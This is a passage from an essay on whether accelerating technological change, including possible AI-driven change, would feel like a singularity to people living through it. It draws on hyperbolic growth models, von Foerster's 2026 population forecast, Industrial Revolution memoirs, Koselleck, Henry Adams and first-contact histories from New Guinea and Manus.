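x doubles each time T − t halves, so every doubling takes half of the remaining time. If T is twenty years away, the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. After ten doublings, x has grown 1,024-fold and about seven days remain. After twenty doublings, about ten minutes remain. An exponential that doubles every two years also grows 1,024-fold in twenty years, but its doublings don't get shorter.

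On the hyperbola, how much x grows during a student's course depends on when the course begins. During a three-year course that begins twenty years before T, x rises by only 18 percent. It grows 2.5-fold if the course begins five years before T, fourfold if it begins four years before, and about 32-fold if it begins three years and five weeks before. So this curve does have a knee on a human clock, a little more than one course length before T. People with longer commitments reach it earlier, so a medical student would reach it years before an apprentice who needs only six months.

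For most of its length, though, the hyperbola grows more slowly than an exponential with a 7-month doubling time. Its proportional growth rate is 1/(T − t), which exceeds the exponential's only in the last ten months or so before T. Until the final year, then, anyone who dreads a finite-time singularity but regards steady 7-month doublings as ordinary fears the slower process more.

AI task length has not followed this simple hyperbola. METR compared curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. Most of the later speed-up came after that comparison, but a hyperbola that needed seven months for its next doubling in March 2025 would have reached infinity by May 2026. The trend could still be a milder curve with slowly shrinking doubling times or a switch from one exponential to a steeper one,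 and a few years of data can hardly distinguish the two.

### If the person speeds up as well

Everything above is measured in ordinary clock time. Someone whose mind sped up would experience more time in each clock hour, so the amount of change per hour she experienced could be quite different. The derivation below is an illustration made for this question. It doesn't come from the literature, and nobody has fitted it to real people.

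Suppose that x follows the hyperbola and that a person's speed of thought and adaptation grows as (T − t)^(−a). If a is zero, she stays as she is. The larger a is, the more steeply she speeds up towards T. Measured on the wall clock, x grows at the proportional rate 1/(T − t). Dividing this by her speed gives the change she meets per unit of her own time:

(T − t)^(−1) ÷ (T − t)^(−a) = (T − t)^(a − 1).

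At a = 1 the exponent is zero, so the felt pace is constant. If a is below 1, the felt pace grows without limit as T approaches. If a is above 1, it falls, because she is speeding up faster than the world.

In the twenty-year case, the wall-clock pace has risen about a thousandfold by the time a week is left. An unaltered person feels the full increase. If a person's thinking has sped up with a = 1/2, she thinks 32 times as fast as before and still feels a 32-fold rise. With a = 1, she thinks a thousand times as fast and feels no acceleration. With a = 2, she thinks a million times as fast, and the world seems a thousand times slower to her than when she started.

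When a = 1, every doubling takes equally long on her clock, and there are infinitely many of them to come. She experiences endless exponential growth, while an outsider records a hyperbola with a fixed end. This is Lorrey's singularity that always stays in the future, and it requires an exponent of at least 1. With a = 1/2, she gets forty years of her own time before T instead of twenty.

The American physicist Charles Misner made a related argument in 1969 about the start of the universe. The universe has a finite age in years, but measuring a year requires something that can keep time, and no planet or atom could have done so near the beginning. In the model Misner studied, tracing the universe backwards reveals infinitely many oscillations, each shorter than the one after it. A clock that counted them would have ticked infinitely often, so he argued that the universe is in a meaningful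 sense infinitely old. In both cases, infinitely many events fit into a finite time. However, Misner's oscillations follow from his equations, whereas we are only assuming that a mind speeds up towards T.

The result also depends on what counts as change. The formula uses proportional change, so going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Kevin Kenny, in a comment on Felten's CITP post, says that people perceive most things this way. But if someone has to deal with every new tool or rule separately, the absolute number matters, and the same steps give (T − t)^(a − 2). That person would then need a = 2 just to keep up. Thinking fast would also leave them waiting for anything that can't be hurried, including other people.

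### The formula that ran out on 13 November 2026

The most famous finite-time singularity in human affairs was a forecast of world population. Demographers usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. A whole population might then act like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger one might play better. So they let the growth rate rise with the number of people and fitted the result to 24 estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958:

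N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola above. The estimates were typically within about 7 percent of the curve, and the end date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. According to Yakovenko, the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. *Time*'s *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe people would really multiply to infinity. The paper itself called for a "peoplo-stat", a control on birth rates that would keep families to just over two children.

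The formula tracked population well for decades, but accounts differ on when it stopped doing so. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was ahead of the formula at the halfway point, which he places in 1994. Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

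Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the size of the world's population with its growth rate. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* says the growth rate peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, while the population fell behind the formula around 1993. Matching the formula required growth of only about 1.6 percent in 1963, so the population had built up a lead that took a generation to disappear. By 1993 it required 3 percent, a rate the world had never reached.

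This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to recognise a singularity from inside. Population stopped following a curve towards infinity in the 1960s, but someone who watched only the headcount could have believed it was still on that curve for another thirty years, because the data were good and the formula kept fitting them.

On that day, Pulse's *Scientists predicted the world would end today, November 13, 2026* (2026) put the world's population at about 8.3 billion. The formula had predicted 27 billion for 2020. Newer extrapolations haven't obviously done better. Yakovenko predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The November 2026 estimate is already above that peak, though he fitted a data series with slightly lower figures. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

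The economist Javier Birchenall thinks that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he mistook a passing phase for a permanent law. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BCE who, by extending the trend since the start of farming, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev gives a more specific reason why such growth could not last. Falling mortality, especially among children, drove the growth of recent centuries. Once few children die, that source of growth is exhausted, and there is a limit to how many children a woman can bear.

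Yakovenko suggests more generally that a pattern holding over a wide range of scales tends to break at the size of the smallest part. On a hyperbola, the time left before the curve reaches infinity always equals the time population would need to grow by a factor of 2.7 at its current percentage growth rate. He argues that the pattern has to fail when this time shrinks to about a human lifespan. Population could never double in a week, because people take years to grow up and have children.

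So the length of a human generation stopped this singularity. That is much weaker evidence against fast growth in machine intelligence, because copying software doesn't take a generation. Building chip factories and power stations and running experiments also take time, and any of these might limit growth, but we can't work out where that limit is from population data.

### Whether history only seems to converge

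The impression that everything is speeding up towards the present may have a more ordinary cause. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Jürgen Schmidhuber dates major developments in human history by counting eighty-year lifetimes back from a point he calls Omega, which he sets at 2040. The spread of modern humans from Africa comes 512 lifetimes before Omega, the bow and arrow 256, and agriculture 128. Writing, Greek philosophy and Chinese printing follow at 64, 32 and 16, and the gaps keep halving down to the World Wide Web, half a lifetime before Omega. The dates fit this pattern to within about 10 percent.

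He then undermines it by admitting that he may have picked the events that suit him, since he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see Omega. He also imagines a historian in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had come 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in about 1540.

Schmidhuber's explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give about the same amount of memory to each of a series of periods that double in length as they go back. The last forty years get one share, the eighty before them get another, and so on, so people remember only a few events from the longer periods. In any century, people who list the events they remember will find that the gaps between them shrink towards their own day. Kurzweil's chart of major events similarly measures time backwards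 from the present on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold stretch equal space. When a blogger extended the chart to the present and found the singularity there, Kurzweil objected that such a line shows past acceleration but cannot validly be extended.

We can test Schmidhuber's suggestion against population counts, which don't depend on which events people find memorable. Johansen and Sornette report in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that both population and economic output grew faster than exponentially for most of known history. Paul Christiano, in another comment on Felten's CITP post, makes the same point with round numbers, saying that population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. The early figures are rough, but errors of memory could hardly produce a thousandfold rise in the growth rate, so Schmidhuber's suggestion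 can't explain away the long-run acceleration.

Memory does better at explaining the date. If a list reflects a real singularity, people in different centuries should calculate roughly the same end point. If it reflects memory, the end point should move with the person making the list, as it does for the historian in 1525. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that their curve passes this test. They said that, with the formula and the evidence of his day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But Yakovenko fits the data up to 1700 with a slower curve, which becomes infinite only in 3130. He finds that growth became roughly four times faster around 1700, with the turn to fossil fuels. On his figures, Elizabeth would have been wrong by eleven centuries. Estimates from modern data disagree too. Johansen and Sornette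 arrived at 2052, give or take ten years.

Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, yet lists of great events still converge on the present, as we would expect if the memory argument is right. So a person's conviction that history is rushing to a climax in her lifetime is very weak evidence of a rupture, because people could feel the same way in quiet centuries. The memory argument doesn't apply to foresight, which depends on the actual rate of change over the next few years.

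### A century in a decade, a year or a hundred hours

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue, without invoking infinite growth, that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. They ask readers to imagine that the changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast. In that version of history, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima less than four months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. People walk on the Moon in 1929.

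A nurse who began a three-year course in January 1925 would qualify to work in the hospitals of 1955. Her first textbooks would not mention penicillin. She could presumably learn about it on the wards, as real nurses did, but she would have to relearn much of her job every year or two while living through the Second World War, the atomic bomb and the start of television.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mainly that human decisions and institutions would not speed up with the technology. Governments would have hours for choices that once took days, and a parliament that needs three years to pass a law would be responding to the equivalent of the world thirty years before. But human decisions also made up much of the real century. Wars, vaccine trials and raising children took as long as they did partly because people were involved, and those parts might not get any faster. They would then hold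 back the rest, which makes a uniform tenfold speed-up unlikely. Some parts of life would instead change faster than others, which might be harder to live with than a uniform speed-up.

The same century of change could also come in a year, or within the hundred hours that Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff.

| A century of change takes | A year's worth takes | One night's sleep covers | A three-year course covers |
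|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | about five weeks | about three days' worth | thirty years' worth |
| One year | under four days | about a month's worth | all of it, by the end of the first year |
| A hundred hours | one hour | eight years' worth | all of it, within the first week |

In the hundred-hour case, overload would have almost no time to build up. Most people would experience a few days of alarming news and then a different world. Anyone who survived would almost certainly experience a rupture. For a brief period, people would be completely unable to foresee what came next, and they could not understand the change until it was over.

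If the transition takes a decade, people have time to retrain, though their training may be out of date before they finish. Their sense of what is normal also has time to shift, so they may never agree on a point that divides before from after. The greatest harm would be to foresight, because careers and mortgages last longer than the transition. Overload may well be worst if the transition takes a year. People would have to keep working, feeding children and making decisions throughout, and almost no one would have time to learn a new trade. These inferences rest only on the lengths of time, and they assume that people can still act and that the change isn't simply a disaster.

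An average growth rate also doesn't show when most of the change happens. Suppose a capability grows 1,024-fold over ten years. The nurse would live through one doubling a year if the growth were exponential. If it were hyperbolic, the first four doublings would take almost nine and a half years, and the remaining six would come in the last seven and a half months. If someone surveyed her at the end of the eighth year, she could truthfully say that she had had plenty of time to get used to the change.

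## How people described earlier periods of acceleration

Several hundred working people who lived through the Industrial Revolution left accounts of their lives. Together with later accounts, these are the best evidence of how a large break in economic trends felt to the people living through it. They are most useful on overload and a sense of rupture, which people can describe for themselves. They are less useful on foresight, because few writers recorded their expectations before they knew the outcome. None of these people had met a mind more capable than a human one, so their accounts can't show how anyone would react to that.

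### Half a percent a year

British industrialisation is one of the sharpest bends on a chart of the last thousand years, but it happened slowly. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley's widely used estimates show income per head growing about 0.3 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and about 0.5 percent a year from 1801 to 1831, passing 1 percent only after that. Over thirty years of work, income would grow 16 percent at the 0.5 percent rate, compared with 9 percent at the 0.3 percent rate. Few people could have noticed the difference amid bad harvests and wartime prices.

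The pace of change varied a good deal from place to place. Manchester's population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, so someone who grew old there saw the town change greatly, while a farm labourer's village might look much as it had in his grandfather's day.

Economists writing early in the Industrial Revolution did not foresee the growth that followed. Adam Smith, writing in 1776 as James Watt's first steam engines went into service, explained how machines and the division of labour make a society richer. But he expected every country to eventually reach a "full complement of riches" and stop growing. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press on the food supply. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that feeding more people meant farming worse land, which would raise rents and reduce profits until nobody had a reason to invest. In 1821 he added that machinery could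 harm the workers it replaced.

Malthus's and Ricardo's predictions were reasonably good for the next few years, since real wages rose little before the 1840s. The predictions failed only over a century, and an error over that long a period doesn't count as a loss of foresight.

The change also had no settled name while it was happening. French writers were comparing the new factories to a political revolution by the 1830s, and Friedrich Engels wrote of an industrial revolution in 1845. English readers mostly learned the phrase from Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884. Emma Griffin (2022) points out in *Writing about Life Writing* that people without the later vocabulary still knew that something unprecedented was happening to the economy. By the mid-nineteenth century, they were arguing about it as the "Condition of England".

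### What working people wrote

Most educated observers described industrialization as a loss. John Stuart Mill thought machines had only allowed more people to live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment". In *Liberty's Dawn*, Griffin (2014) used hundreds of autobiographies that working people wrote between 1760 and 1900 to find out whether workers agreed. Counts of her collection for the industrial period range from just over 300 to nearly 400.

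According to Griffin's *Working class autobiography in the industrial revolution* (2013), the biggest change for these writers was the amount of work available. Before industry came, labourers had been idle for much of the year, and even blacksmiths and shoemakers struggled because their neighbours could not pay them. In the towns there were factories to build, machines to repair and goods to weigh and cart, and people with wages bought bread and furniture from each other. The men also valued being able to go to night school after hours, choose a church, join a union or get drunk where no employer would see them. William Aitken, who campaigned in Manchester for working men's right to vote, called his fellow campaigners "sons of freedom".

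John Lincoln's memoir, which Griffin found in a Norfolk archive, shows how little the economic break might matter in a person's account of their own life. Born in 1777, Lincoln worked as a farm servant and footman until a friend wrote to him in 1807 about jobs at the Woolwich arsenal. The work there was light, and he earned up to 38 shillings a week. When peace came in 1814, the government laid him off, and he ended up as a day labourer in Norfolk, partly supported by the parish.

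Lincoln had a strong sense of rupture, but it had nothing to do with steam or factories. He placed the turning point at his religious conversion, rather than at Woolwich, where a historian would probably put it. He went to church one Sunday in about 1816, out of "curiosity and Pride", because his employer had given him some decent clothes. He was converted there, and he later preached to his neighbours in his own cottage.

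Handloom weavers had more reason to blame the machines. Mechanical spinning came first, and for several decades its cheap yarn gave weavers plenty of work. Then manufacturers adopted the power loom. A cotton weaver who had earned around 20 shillings a week early in the century was often earning six or seven by the 1830s. The trade employed some 240,000 people in the 1820s and had lost most of them by 1850. A boy who took it up in 1805 made a sensible choice on the evidence he had, but by the age of forty he could not feed his children.

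The weaver is the period's clearest case of lost foresight, because machinery had at first made his trade prosper. He fits Toffler's idea of future shock less well, because his loom and cottage had hardly changed and he understood exactly why he was poor. His pay had collapsed, which would distress anyone, whether it happened quickly or slowly.

The economic historian Jane Humphries, in *Through the Mill*, her review of *Liberty's Dawn*, objects that the autobiographers were people who had done well in life. She agrees that their parents were typical of the working class, but the writers had selected themselves by having a story they wanted to tell, with titles such as *Climbing the Ladder* and *Onward and Upward*. Of the 350 people she counts in Griffin's sample, only 12 who came from the countryside remained farm workers. Humphries also asks why children started work younger if their fathers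 were earning more, and answers that employers broke skilled trades into simpler jobs, which pushed down men's wages and created work for children.

Griffin partly answers this by pointing out that cheap schools had put writing within reach of very poor people, and that some of the autobiographers had clearly failed. John Hemmingway, for example, entered a cotton mill at eight, and in old age he sold his wedding ring and moved into a cellar. Pat Hudson (2013), reviewing Griffin's book *Liberty's Dawn*, notes that Griffin does not want to replace a gloomy account with a cheerful one.

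Both sides also cite Benjamin Shaw, a mechanic in the Lancashire mills. Griffin lists him among the writers who remarked on good industrial pay, while Humphries describes how he lost a leg, his wife and four of his children, and quotes his verdict that he "wrought hard – lived poor". Shaw may well have meant both remarks. Memoirs like his are good evidence that many men did not experience industrialisation as a catastrophe, but they can't show how many, because the people it destroyed were the least likely to write.

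Women's experiences are less well recorded. Working-class women hardly appear among the autobiographers until the generation born around 1870. Griffin finds in the later memoirs that higher wages for men often did little for their families. Of almost 500 writers who grew up with a father at home, fewer than half clearly describe one who worked steadily and shared everything he earned. Molly Murphy, who later became a nurse, remembered her father resigning as a factory foreman on principle after a failed strike. She wrote that with a family of six to feed, "it was just silly". A reader with only his account would not know that she had lost a comfortable home while he gained freedom from the new economy.

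### When the past stopped being a guide

These memoirs are mostly about work and family. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck studied the broader relation between what people had known and what they thought would come. He called the first their space of experience and the second their horizon of expectation. He argued that people in a farming village drew nearly all their expectations from what their parents and grandparents had been through. New tools spread so slowly that nobody had to give up what they already knew. Koselleck admitted that this picture was simplified.

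Reinhart Koselleck argued that people once based their expectations of life in this world on past experience, and that the decisive shift came between about 1750 and 1850, when they began to expect a different future. Earlier prophecies of the end of the world had not changed those expectations. Several generations usually passed between failed prophecies, and believers took each failure as a sign that the next date was more likely to be right. Machiavelli had advised anyone who wanted to know the future to study the past, but Kant thought a forecast that only repeated what had already happened was hardly a forecast at all.

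The people Koselleck quotes sound disoriented. One wrote in 1799 that the French Revolution "appeared to mock all historical wisdom". Friedrich Perthes observed that the incompatible worlds of 1750, 1789 and 1815 existed at once in living grandfathers, fathers and sons. The poet and politician Alphonse de Lamartine counted eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790, and in 1851 he felt that yesterday already belonged to the distant past.

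For a man in Lamartine's position, this was a loss of foresight, since his career depended on who governed France. But revolutions and wars caused much of that loss. Koselleck's witnesses wrote about public affairs, and it is much less clear that a mill hand had become worse at predicting the next year or two of his own life.

Industrialisation may have taken away people's foresight about the sort of world their children would live in, while improving their foresight about survival and income. A villager in 1700 could say what work her son would do if he grew up, but not whether he would grow up or whether there would be bread in spring. Factory work, when there was any, paid every week, and Griffin's writers valued that. Nobody has forecasts from 1700 and 1850 to compare, so this is an inference.

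Part of Koselleck's thesis was that political words such as "liberty" and "revolution" changed their meaning unusually fast in these decades. Ryan Heuser, a literary historian, tested this with word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it, so that a change in usage can be measured as a distance. In *Computing Koselleck* (2023), he found two periods of rapid change between 1720 and 1960. King's College London's announcement of a talk on the same research, also titled *Computing Koselleck*, dates them to 1770–1830 and the early twentieth century and lists British periodicals as his source. Words became more abstract in the first period and more concrete and commercial in the second.

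This supports Koselleck's dates but makes his period less special, because if British writers went through another such upheaval around 1910, then 1800 was not the only great divide. A word can also change its meaning quickly without anybody's plans going wrong.

Julia Angster's *'Sattelzeit'* (2024), named after Koselleck's term for the period around 1800, disputes that it was a real epoch. Koselleck had treated the break as an interpretation that people of the time put on their own experience. West German historians of the 1970s, influenced by American theories of modernisation, then took the interpretation for a fact and divided all history into premodern and modern. People around 1800 did say repeatedly that they were entering a new age, but it is doubtful that their statements show a clean break in everyone's life.

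### Trains and nerves

Railways brought the change to people who cared little about politics. The cultural historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch collected their reactions in *The Railway Journey* (1977). Early trains went about three times as fast as a stagecoach, and travellers often wrote that steam had annihilated space and time. When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine felt as if the mountains and forests of every country were advancing on Paris.

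Early railway passengers complained that the view was a blur and that looking at it tired them. They were looking at the hedges and flowers beside the track, as they would have from a coach. Later passengers looked into the distance, where things seemed to move past more slowly, or read a book. Doctors diagnosed "railway spine" in people who became ill after a crash without any visible injury. Schivelbusch suggested that passengers had grown used to train travel and forgotten the danger, so an accident shocked them more.

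On this evidence, people felt overloaded until they learned a new way to look out of a train window, and learning it took much less than a lifetime. His sources are literate travellers, often professional writers with a taste for dramatic images. The sequence is still believable, but it depended on trains staying roughly the same after the first big jump, for long enough that a habit learned in one year still worked the next. That condition may not hold elsewhere.

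George Beard, a New York doctor, thought modern life did lasting damage to the nerves. In *American Nervousness* (1881), he described an epidemic of exhaustion, headaches, insomnia and morbid fears, which he called neurasthenia. He blamed steam power, the telegraph, newspapers, the sciences and the mental activity of women. He compared the nervous system to an electric generator that supplies a row of lamps. If someone keeps adding lamps, the current eventually becomes too weak to keep them all lit. Toffler made much the same argument when he described the mind as having a limited capacity for novelty, though he compared it to a different machine.

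Beard had patients but no comparison group, and he tended to attribute the disease to being civilised and hard-working, which flattered his paying patients. American doctors largely stopped diagnosing it in the first half of the twentieth century, just as cars, radio and electric light were reaching most households. If technology had been overloading the nerves, the disease should have become more common. This isn't conclusive evidence against him, because doctors may only have given the same complaints new names.

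### Henry Adams does the arithmetic

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, Henry Adams estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. By his estimate, engines had become three to four times better at turning coal into power over those sixty years, so the tonnage only had to grow 16- to 21-fold. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it for each decade back to 1835, and got 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

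Henry Adams admitted he was guessing about earlier centuries. He proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said the choice mattered little if one accepted that there had been acceleration. He also recalled how confidently people had expected it to stop. He wrote that two generations, along with Mill, had talked of a stationary period to come, and that everyone who was old in the 1840s had died believing in it.

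Adams described several features of a subjective singularity. Before he was six, he had seen four impossible things become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the photograph. As an old man in Paris, he never went down the Champs Élysées without expecting an accident. He believed that the average mind had given up on understanding science by 1850, and that only one or two hundred people could follow the mathematics of the new physics. He was also a gifted ironist, and his description of himself as a timid elderly gentleman was part of the irony.

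Henry Adams wrote that, at the rate of progress since 1800, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. They would think in ways too complex for earlier people to imagine, and the nineteenth century would seem as childish to them as the fourth. The Kenyon Review's *Back to the Future* warns against turning Adams into a "Yankee Nostradamus", but he did want to chart the next fifty years, so it is fair to check his predictions.

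The world's power did not keep doubling every decade, which would have multiplied it about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000. Energy use grew about tenfold and coal output about sixfold, and better engines make up only a small part of the difference. Adams was too cautious about atomic energy, however. Radium had convinced him that every atom held immense power, and he joked that bombs would double in force every ten years. At that rate, they would have been about 16 times as powerful by the 1940s. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, when the largest ordinary bombs held only a few tons of explosive.

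In a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Henry Adams calculated when thought would reach the limit of its possibilities. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase had lasted 300 years and ended in 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. With a different assumption about the phases, he got 2025.

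He wrote that the human mind had reacted successfully to new forces for five or ten thousand years and that nothing yet proved it would fail, "but it would need to jump". He thought that one more generation of growth at the same rate would require a new kind of social mind. The next generation did cope, but power grew much more slowly than he had assumed, so their success doesn't refute him.

### The larger change and the larger shock

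If more material change made life feel more like a singularity, the people who lived through the most change should have reported the greatest shock. The economist Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) suggests that Americans who lived between 1870 and 1940 are good candidates. In 1870 American households carried their own water and fuel, lit their rooms with oil or candles and depended on horses. By 1940 most city homes had running water, an indoor toilet and electric light, and many families owned a car. Someone from today could live in the 1940 home without much instruction, but would hardly know how to get through a day in the 1870 one.

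Gordon's productivity figures show the same pattern, with a delay while industry learned to use electricity and engines. He tracks the part of growth that more hours, machines or schooling do not explain, which is a rough measure of innovation. It was almost 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and about a third of that from 1970 to 2014. After 1970 the changes were concentrated in entertainment, communication and computing, while kitchens and roads stayed much the same. His figures end before the current wave of AI and leave out much of the value of things people get for free.

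Complaints about the pace of change don't follow this curve. Beard wrote in 1881 and Adams in 1904, before the fastest growth. Toffler's best-seller appeared in 1970, just as that growth was ending, and talk of ever faster change continued through the slower decades that followed. This suggests that the amount people complain about the pace of change is a poor guide to the actual pace. But nobody asked people the same question in 1900, 1940 and 1990, so we can't conclude that people in 1940 felt the change less than their grandchildren did.

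In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) makes Gordon's comparison within his own family. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, the atomic bomb and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. One reader had the same impression until he tried listing what had changed since 1957 and found that each item reminded him of others. He came to think that his grandparents had seen a few big changes and he had seen a great many that he took for granted until someone mentioned them.

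This shifting baseline makes any comparison between generations suspect, because people think of the changes their grandparents lived through as a short list of marvels and of their own as ordinary life. Nordmann also doesn't say how his grandmother felt about the changes she lived through. She was among the first in her neighbourhood to own a car, in 1924, and may have enjoyed the changes.

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson describes driving his elderly mother along the new bypass around her small town, past the neon signs of Walmart and McDonald's, twenty years after Elvis Presley died. She sat up, looked around in delight and asked, "What happened here?" Bisson's answer was that the singularity had happened, within her lifetime. She had lived through all of it, and at least that evening she experienced it as a pleasant surprise.

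### A singularity already behind us

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the same claim about a longer period in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He writes that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He lists what people expect of a singularity and finds each item in the nineteenth century. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses failed to forecast it. Life changed in a deep and disorienting way, distance mattered less, and people and machines grew together. Vast inhuman systems for processing information also appeared, which he identifies as markets and bureaucracies.

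Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but most of the list is sound. The last item is weak and has the same problem as Sullivan's companies. Shalizi himself concedes that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are. So the nineteenth century perhaps had very fast change and an unpredictable outcome, but no superintelligence. Weavers and Adams were disoriented, but Lincoln's memoir shows little sign of disorientation.

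The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says*, takes up Shalizi's argument and divides the change into two periods. The possibilities opened up from 1750 to 1870, and today's pattern of life took shape from 1870 to 2010. His dates only partly overlap with Shalizi's, which suggests that a singularity might be hard to date even afterwards.

Hindsight makes such dates look firmer than they were. *On the Notion of Historical Discontinuity* (2005) distinguishes what people are aware of during a period from what they make of it later, and argues that calling a period a transition requires seeing it as continuous with something before or after it. A mill worker in 1800 could not know that he was near the beginning of a transition. Later generations also interpreted the break differently. Angster recounts that conservative German historians between the world wars saw the years around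 1800 as the loss of a wholesome, orderly world, while their successors in the 1970s saw them as the start of progress.

Hindsight can also shape how people describe their own lives. Working people usually wrote their autobiographies decades after the events, when they knew which of their choices had turned out well. Someone writing after 1884 could also use Toynbee's idea of an industrial revolution as a turning point, which Lincoln, writing in the 1830s, could not. Diaries and letters would be better evidence of whether people felt a rupture at the time, because someone writing in 1810 did not know which of that year's changes would last.

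## Communities that met a far more advanced technology within one lifetime

Industrialisation took several generations to reach most British families. In parts of New Guinea and northern Australia, people who made their axes from stone encountered steel, rifles or aircraft within a few years, along with the strangers who owned them. Hardly anyone in these communities had helped bring about the change. Their situation is the closest to that of the nurse without new aids, and their experience is a test of Sullivan's expectation that people who stand still while others advance will be lost.

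### The first strangers in the New Guinea highlands

In 1930 around a million people lived in the highlands of New Guinea, and few of them had ever dealt with anyone from more than a few valleys away. Most Europeans believed these mountains were nearly empty until that year, when the Australian gold prospector Michael Leahy walked in with a partner and carriers from the coast and found valleys full of gardens. In 1933 he went on into the Wahgi valley with his brother Dan. *First Contact*, a film (1983) and book (1987) by Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson, records highlanders' memories of Leahy's arrival.

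Many witnesses said they had taken the strangers for the dead. Some recognised a lost relative among the carriers and wept, while others took the strangers for beings from the sky. This was a reasonable first guess, because everyone they knew of was either a neighbour or an ancestor. People tested it by spying on the strangers as they relieved themselves and inspecting the excrement, which smelled like anyone else's. Women who slept with the strangers also reported that they were human men.

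This seems to have taken days or weeks when the party stayed in one place. If the party moved on after a night or two, people had little to examine and could keep their first explanation until the next visit. So people did lose their understanding of what was happening, but their confusion about what the strangers were was short. They puzzled for far longer over where the aeroplane came from and why these men owned so much.

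The Chokleng of southern Brazil began with even less. Métraux, in *The Revolution of the Ax*, retells their story of a hunting party that came upon a path where someone had cut the branches instead of twisting or bending them. The hunters followed footprints that matched no animal they knew, and killed the white men they found. They couldn't guess what the cooking pots were for and broke them, but within a day they had tried out the axes and understood their use.

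These people were frightened, but not bewildered in the way a chimpanzee would be. The highlanders' memories call for some caution, because the witnesses were recalling events from fifty years earlier, and the people Leahy's party shot left no account. By the time the witnesses spoke, many had been to church, worked for wages and come to find their first reactions funny.

### Manus and the New Way

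The American anthropologist Margaret Mead studied one community twice and could see how it had changed. In 1928 she and Reo Fortune lived in Pere, a village of houses on stilts over a lagoon off Manus, an island north of New Guinea. CDAMM's *The Paliau Movement*, an entry in a dictionary of movements that expect a transformed world, describes what they found. Families paid for marriages with great exchanges of food and valuables, and a young couple might spend years repaying the relatives who had financed theirs. Each household kept the skull of a dead kinsman. They believed his ghost protected the family and punished its moral lapses with illness, and they replaced a ghost that did this badly.

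During the war, the Allies built a vast base at the eastern end of the island, and Manus people saw more machinery in a few months than they had seen in their lives. Mead called her chapter on it "The unforeseeable". According to the Kirkus review of *New Lives for Old*, the Americans' generosity and concern for individuals also impressed the islanders.

The reforms came from a Manus man, Paliau Maloat, who had been in charge of about 300 indigenous police in the colonial town of Rabaul. In October 1946 he came home to argue that the marriage exchanges exhausted people and kept them poor. He called his programme the New Way. He wanted villages to unite across the old ethnic lines, hereditary rank to end, men and women to live as equals, and everyone to work for a common prosperity. Many high-status elders objected, but most others who heard him agreed.

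When Mead returned in 1953 with two research assistants, Theodore Schwartz and Lenora Shargo, Pere stood on dry land and had merged with several other villages. Mead presented this as a success in *New lives for old* (1956). She concluded that rapid change can be easier than piecemeal change, because a society's habits support one another and a single new habit fits badly among old ones. People who take up cotton clothes without soap, needles or somewhere to store them may end up dirtier than they were when they wore leaves. If they change their houses, clothes, work and manners together, each new habit makes the others easier.

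This contradicts Toffler, who thought strain rises with the total amount of change. If Mead is right, a community that changed unevenly would suffer more than one that changed just as much but evenly. But her evidence comes from one place, and she had no comparable island that changed bit by bit.

### What Mead's hosts kept from her

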